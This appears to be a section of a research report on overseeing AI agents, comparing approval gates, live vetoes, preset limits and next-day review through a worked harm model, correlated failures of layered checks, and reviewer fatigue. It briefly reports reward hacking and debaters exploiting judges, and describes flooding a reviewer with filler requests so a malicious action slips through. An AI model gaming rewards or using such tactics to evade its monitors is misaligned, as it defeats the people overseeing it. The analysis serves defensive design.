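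Carro and colleagues cite two studies from 2026 that trained models through debate. Kenton and colleagues found that debate led to less reward hacking than ordinary feedback from an AI. Reward hacking means getting high scores without doing the task as intended. Wells and colleagues found that debate improved mathematical reasoning, but the debaters also learned to exploit weaknesses in the judge. Better training can make an agent less likely to write a bad program, but it cannot stop the program after somebody has run it.

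At an approval gate, the same methods help a person decide whether to approve, but the control comes from the gate. If the manager's company installs new programs automatically every night, even a perfect critique that reaches her the next morning comes too late to prevent any permanent damage from the first run. Scalable oversight raises the detection rate but does not change the coverage or remediation rates.

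It also takes time. A live reviewer who waits for a critique or a debate has to fit that into the time to harm as well:

$$t_{\text{notice}} + t_{\text{review}} + t_{\text{understand}} + t_{\text{act}} < t_{\text{harm}}$$

The debates in Carro and colleagues' experiment ran to as many as 600 words, which takes about two and a half minutes to read at 240 words a minute. A typical turn in Claude Code lasts 45 seconds, and the PocketOS database was deleted in nine seconds. A person whose only power is a veto would still be reading when the agent finished. An AI judge reads much faster, but it can be less accurate when it works quickly. Fable 5 matched 48% of the TASTE labels at its lowest effort setting and 60% at its highest.

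There is no deadline at a gate, but the reading time adds up. If an agent takes 1,000 actions and the user reads a debate about each one, she needs about 42 hours. By Anthropic's estimate, 0.8% of actions, or eight of these, cannot be undone. Reading debates about only those eight would take her 20 minutes, but something other than the agent's own judgment would have to pick them out.

After the event, a critic can spend all night checking a log that the person reading it would not understand. This helps with the tidying program if the server keeps deleted files for 30 days, because the log reader can then restore every lost version and have the sorting step corrected. Old logs are also the easiest place to test a critic, since a company can plant known faults in them and count how many the critic finds before trusting it with a live decision.

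Reviewers can take longer over a code change than over a live command, because the change does nothing until somebody runs it. The manager can hold the 6,000 lines for a week while several different models criticise them and a programmer tests each objection.

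## How much risk each property removes: a worked calculation

A small model can put the safeguards described so far on one scale, by the harm that each one leaves behind.

Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions a day, five of them are dangerous, and each dangerous one costs €1,000 on average if nobody stops or repairs it. All three numbers are assumptions. If $n$ is the number of dangerous actions, $L$ the average loss and $s$ the share that somebody or something stops or repairs, the remaining harm is

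$$H = n \times L \times (1 - s)$$

With no safeguard, the company loses €5,000 a day.

Even the count of five depends on who is counting. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, had a language model label the same 125 agent actions in three roles. It called 87 safe in the "pragmatic" role and only 45 in the "cautious" role.

### Five options

If the user must approve every action, she sees all 1,000 requests. Her detection rate in the model is 5%, the rate Anthropic measured among testers who had already answered 50 or more prompts.

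With approval of a selected few, she sees only the actions that a fast automated filter flags. In Anthropic's tests, the first stage of its check flagged 8.5% of ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. At those rates she would get about 89 requests a day, and one in 19 would be dangerous instead of one in 200. Under the model's assumption that she recognises half of the dangerous requests, this option stops 0.934 × 0.5, or 46.7%, of dangerous actions.

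Under the model's assumptions, the person holding the live veto watches 80% of the time and, while watching, recognises 70% of the dangerous actions slow enough to interrupt. The veto therefore stops 56% of slow dangerous actions (0.8 × 0.7) and no fast ones.

We also assume that limits set in advance block half of the dangerous actions. Some evidence supports a figure of that size. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) tested 174 rules that match patterns in the text of an agent's proposed action. The rules missed about 6% of the dangerous actions in the collection used to tune them, but 53% in a collection about cloud systems, which they had not been written for.

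We assume the next-day reviewer finds 60% of the dangerous actions. This is far above the approver's 5% because the reviewer can look for missing files and unexpected bills instead of having to predict what a command will do. However, he can repair only what is still reversible.

| Option | Harm in seconds, nothing reversible | Harm in seconds, 90% reversible next day | Harm after an hour, nothing reversible |
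| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Approval of every action | €4,750 | €4,750 | €4,750 |
| Approval of a selected few | €2,665 | €2,665 | €2,665 |
| Live veto | €5,000 | €5,000 | €2,200 |
| Limits set in advance | €2,500 | €2,500 | €2,500 |
| Next-day review | €5,000 | €2,300 | €5,000 |

An email containing private records belongs in the first column, and a deleted file that the server keeps for 30 days belongs in the second. The third column covers slow efforts, such as persuading a stranger to accept malicious code. Limits remove the most risk in the first column, review in the second, and the veto in the third.

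A slightly different assumption would reverse the gaps of a few hundred euros between the leading options, so they mean little. The €5,000 entries are much firmer because no amount of attention would change them.

### When each option wins

Limits work best against fast, irreversible harm if somebody can describe most of the dangerous actions beforehand. With the numbers above, the rules have to cover more than 46.7% of those actions to beat selective approval. Ordinary users may set rules that cover far less. In Yan's experiment, the few "never" rules that participants set stopped 31 of 245 overreaching actions (13%) and blocked 11 actions that the task required. For private data, "never" would have stopped all of the overreach without hindering the task, yet only 10 of 35 participants chose it. At 13% coverage, limits would leave about €4,370 of harm a day, much more than selective approval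 would.

Selective approval removes more risk than limits when the dangerous actions are hard to put into a rule and the person reads carefully. To do better than limits that cover half of the dangerous actions, she has to recognise more than about 54% of those the filter shows her. Yan's participants blocked 59.6% when they reviewed 18 plainly worded actions one by one, so this is possible, but she would have to review 89 requests a day.

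Approving every action can remove more risk than reviewing a filtered shortlist only when there are few actions. If the agent takes 20 actions a day and the person checks each one as well as she would check a shortlist, a filter can't help her catch more dangerous actions and may hide some from her.

The veto can win only on slow harm, and its 56% is the number with the least evidence behind it.

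Next-day review removes more risk than limits do when most of the harm is reversible. With a 60% detection rate, more than 83% of the harm must be reversible for review to beat limits that cover half. Anthropic's estimate that only 0.8% of agents' actions are irreversible doesn't show that this condition is met, because the five dangerous actions could all be among that 0.8%.

Any option that waits for a person also depends on how long the queue gets. *SARC* (Besanson, 2026), a design for enforcing rules on agents while they run, ties the time allowed for a person's answer to the time in which the action can still be undone. If the 1,000 requests arrive over eight hours and each takes a minute to check, 125 arrive each hour and one person can answer 60, so 65 are in the queue after the first hour. If the agent acts first and the company can undo an action for only an hour, the answer to every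 request that arrives after that first hour comes too late. The 89 selected requests arrive at about 11 an hour, which one person can manage for one agent but not for ten. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) lists oversight that "saturates faster than humans can intervene" among the failures it examines.

The average loss doesn't show how much losses vary between actions. Suppose four of the five dangerous actions cost €250 each and the fifth costs €4,000, for the same total of €5,000. A limit that blocks only the fifth stops 20% of the dangerous actions but prevents 80% of the harm, so the best first limit may be a narrow one on the most expensive action.

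### What a person adds to an automated check

Companies usually combine safeguards, and the study of 1,053 testers shows what one combination is worth. Anthropic published enough totals to fill in the whole table by subtraction:

| | Person blocked | Person approved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Check blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Check allowed | 6 | 110 |

The check alone caught 937 commands, or 89.0%. If either the check or the person can block a command, the pair catches 943, or 89.6%. For the agent in the model, having the person answer 1,000 prompts would lower the remaining harm by about €28 a day, from €551 to €522.

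The result is very different if the check asks the person instead of blocking. A dangerous command then stops only when both of them object, which happened 137 times. The catch falls from 89.0% to 13.0%, and the remaining harm rises to about €4,350. So a company can take a good automated check, put a person above it with the power to overrule it, and lose most of the protection. (Testers who knew that a check had already raised an alarm might have been more careful, which the study didn't examine.)

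Evaluations can hide this problem. Yang tested four AI judges that could allow an action, warn about it, block it or refer it to a human. One judge missed 1.4% of the dangerous actions if a referral counted as a catch, and 9.8% if it didn't. Yang had no data on what the human would have done with the referrals.

### Layers that fail together

People caught 6 of the 116 commands that the check missed, or 5.2%, compared with 13.6% of all the commands. If people and the check had failed independently, people would have caught about 16 of the 116. A shortfall this large is unlikely to be due to chance, though with only six commands caught, the true rate could plausibly be from 2% to 11%.

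Multiplying the two miss rates therefore overstates safety. It gives 0.864 × 0.110 = 9.5%, or about 100 missed commands, but the actual number was 110. The error is small here only because the person contributed so little.

It grows when both layers are good. Yang measured this on 560 dangerous actions:

| Pair | Miss rates alone | Both miss, if independent | Both miss, measured |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
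| Rules and an AI judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Two AI judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |

A second AI judge left almost five times as many dangerous actions as multiplication predicts. Yang converts such results into a number of equivalent independent layers:

$$n_{\text{mult}} = \frac{\ln P_{\text{joint}}}{\ln g}$$

$P_{\text{joint}}$ is the share that every layer misses, and $g$ is the geometric mean of the layers' separate miss rates. The two judges together count as about 1.3 layers, and the rules plus a judge count as about 2.1.

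The same formula gives 1.92 for Anthropic's testers and the automated check, where 2 would mean the two layers were independent. The lowest possible value is higher when one layer is much weaker than the other. Here it is 1.88, the result if the testers had missed every command that the check missed. The testers and the check were therefore only about a third of the way from complete overlap to independence, so on this measure they resembled two AI judges more than a judge and a set of rules.

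Choosing the second judge from a different company didn't help much in Yang's tests. A layer's accuracy when used alone also didn't show how much it would add to the others. An extra pack of rules for cloud systems cut the rule layer's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, but it caught nothing that any group of three judges had missed. Yang could not establish why the judges failed together. The difficulty of the cases accounted for 32% to 62% of the excess joint failures, depending on the method. The tests also didn't include an attacker trying to get past the layers, and someone who knows the rules can write an action that matches none of them.

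Safety arguments often assume that safeguards fail independently. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) gives an example in which multiplying the failure probabilities of several safety techniques produces a combined probability of one in ten billion. Engineers who assess industrial plants are stricter. Under layer of protection analysis, they credit a safeguard only if it is independent of the others and of the control system. A presentation by Britain's Health and Safety Laboratory (2016) calls it "problematic" to demonstrate this independence for a human operator, who may rely on the same sensor as the system that has failed. An approver who reads only the agent's own account of a command has the same weakness.

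For the agent in the model, limits and selective approval together would leave about €1,330 of harm a day if their failures were independent, and €2,500 if they overlapped completely. With complete overlap, the person approving actions would catch nothing that the limits miss. A company can measure the overlap by planting dangerous actions and recording which layers catch each one.

### A reviewer with limited capacity

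The detection rates so far were fixed for each option, but the number of requests can itself change how well a person reviews them. Turan models this with a reviewer whose reliability $r$ depends on $\ell$, the number of actions already sent for review:

$$r(\ell) = \max\bigl(0.2,\; 1 - 0.02 \times \max(0,\, \ell - C)\bigr)$$

$C$ is the reviewer's capacity, the number of requests they can review without missing a dangerous action. Each further request lowers the chance of catching a dangerous action by two percentage points, to a minimum of 20%. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action in the first 25 requests, but the chance falls to 60% at the 45th request and 20% from the 65th onwards.

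An automated guard scores each action for risk and sends those above a threshold to the reviewer. If the threshold is high, dangerous actions with low scores go ahead unseen. Lowering it puts more of them in front of the reviewer, but it also adds harmless requests, which use up attention that later dangerous ones will need. Past some point the second effect outweighs the first. Turan ran the model on 125 hand-labelled actions for three capacities:

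| Capacity | Safest share to send for review | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the reviewer sees everything |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In all three cases, sending every action to a person is less safe than sending about two-thirds of them. Turan acknowledges that this result follows from the assumed fatigue rather than from observing people. If reviewers never tired, sending everything would be safest. The percentages also don't transfer to ordinary work, because 83 of the 125 actions were dangerous or needed approval, a very different mix from a real agent's.

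The catch rate among Anthropic's testers fell from about 17% to 5%, which supports the direction of Turan's curve but not its level. Turan's exhausted reviewer catches 20%, more than the testers caught when fresh.

The table applies the model to both reviewers. The second row assumes the rate is 17% for the first 50 requests and 5% afterwards. Both rows assume the dangerous actions are spread evenly through the day.

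| Reviewer | Remaining harm, all 1,000 requests | Remaining harm, 89 selected requests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Turan's formula, capacity 25 | €3,820 | €2,200 |
| Rates based on Anthropic's testers | €4,720 | €4,450 |

Selecting requests helps in both rows, but with the measured rates it saves only €270 a day, because the reviewer was already missing five in six dangerous commands before she got tired. Having fewer prompts would save much more if it also made her read them from the start. The 50% assumed earlier for selective approval depends on this. A sandbox can also reduce the number of prompts. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), Anthropic reported that sandboxing cut Claude Code's prompts by 84%, which would leave this agent's user with 160.

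Scrutiny can also decline over months, which a daily cap would not necessarily fix. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code changes written by AI agents. Their approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of their reviews to 36.8% in the second half, and they wrote 22% fewer comments per review in the last tenth than in the first tenth. Approval of human-written code in the same projects did not rise. The agents' code may have improved, and the researchers did not measure its quality directly. But if reviewers did habituate, a night's rest won't reverse it, and rotating reviewers, as Yu and colleagues suggest, makes more sense than shortening the queue.

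An attacker can exploit a reviewer's limited capacity by flooding them with harmless requests before the malicious one. In Turan's simulation, a cautious guard sends 88% of routine actions to a reviewer with a capacity of 25. After 50 filler actions, the reviewer has seen 44 requests, and the malicious one gets through 40% of the time. A guard that sends only 26% fails in the same way after about 100 filler actions. Sending fewer requests therefore only increases the number of filler actions the attacker needs. Stopping the agent once it reaches an hourly cap on requests would keep the flood from reaching the reviewer, but it would also let an attacker halt the agent's work.
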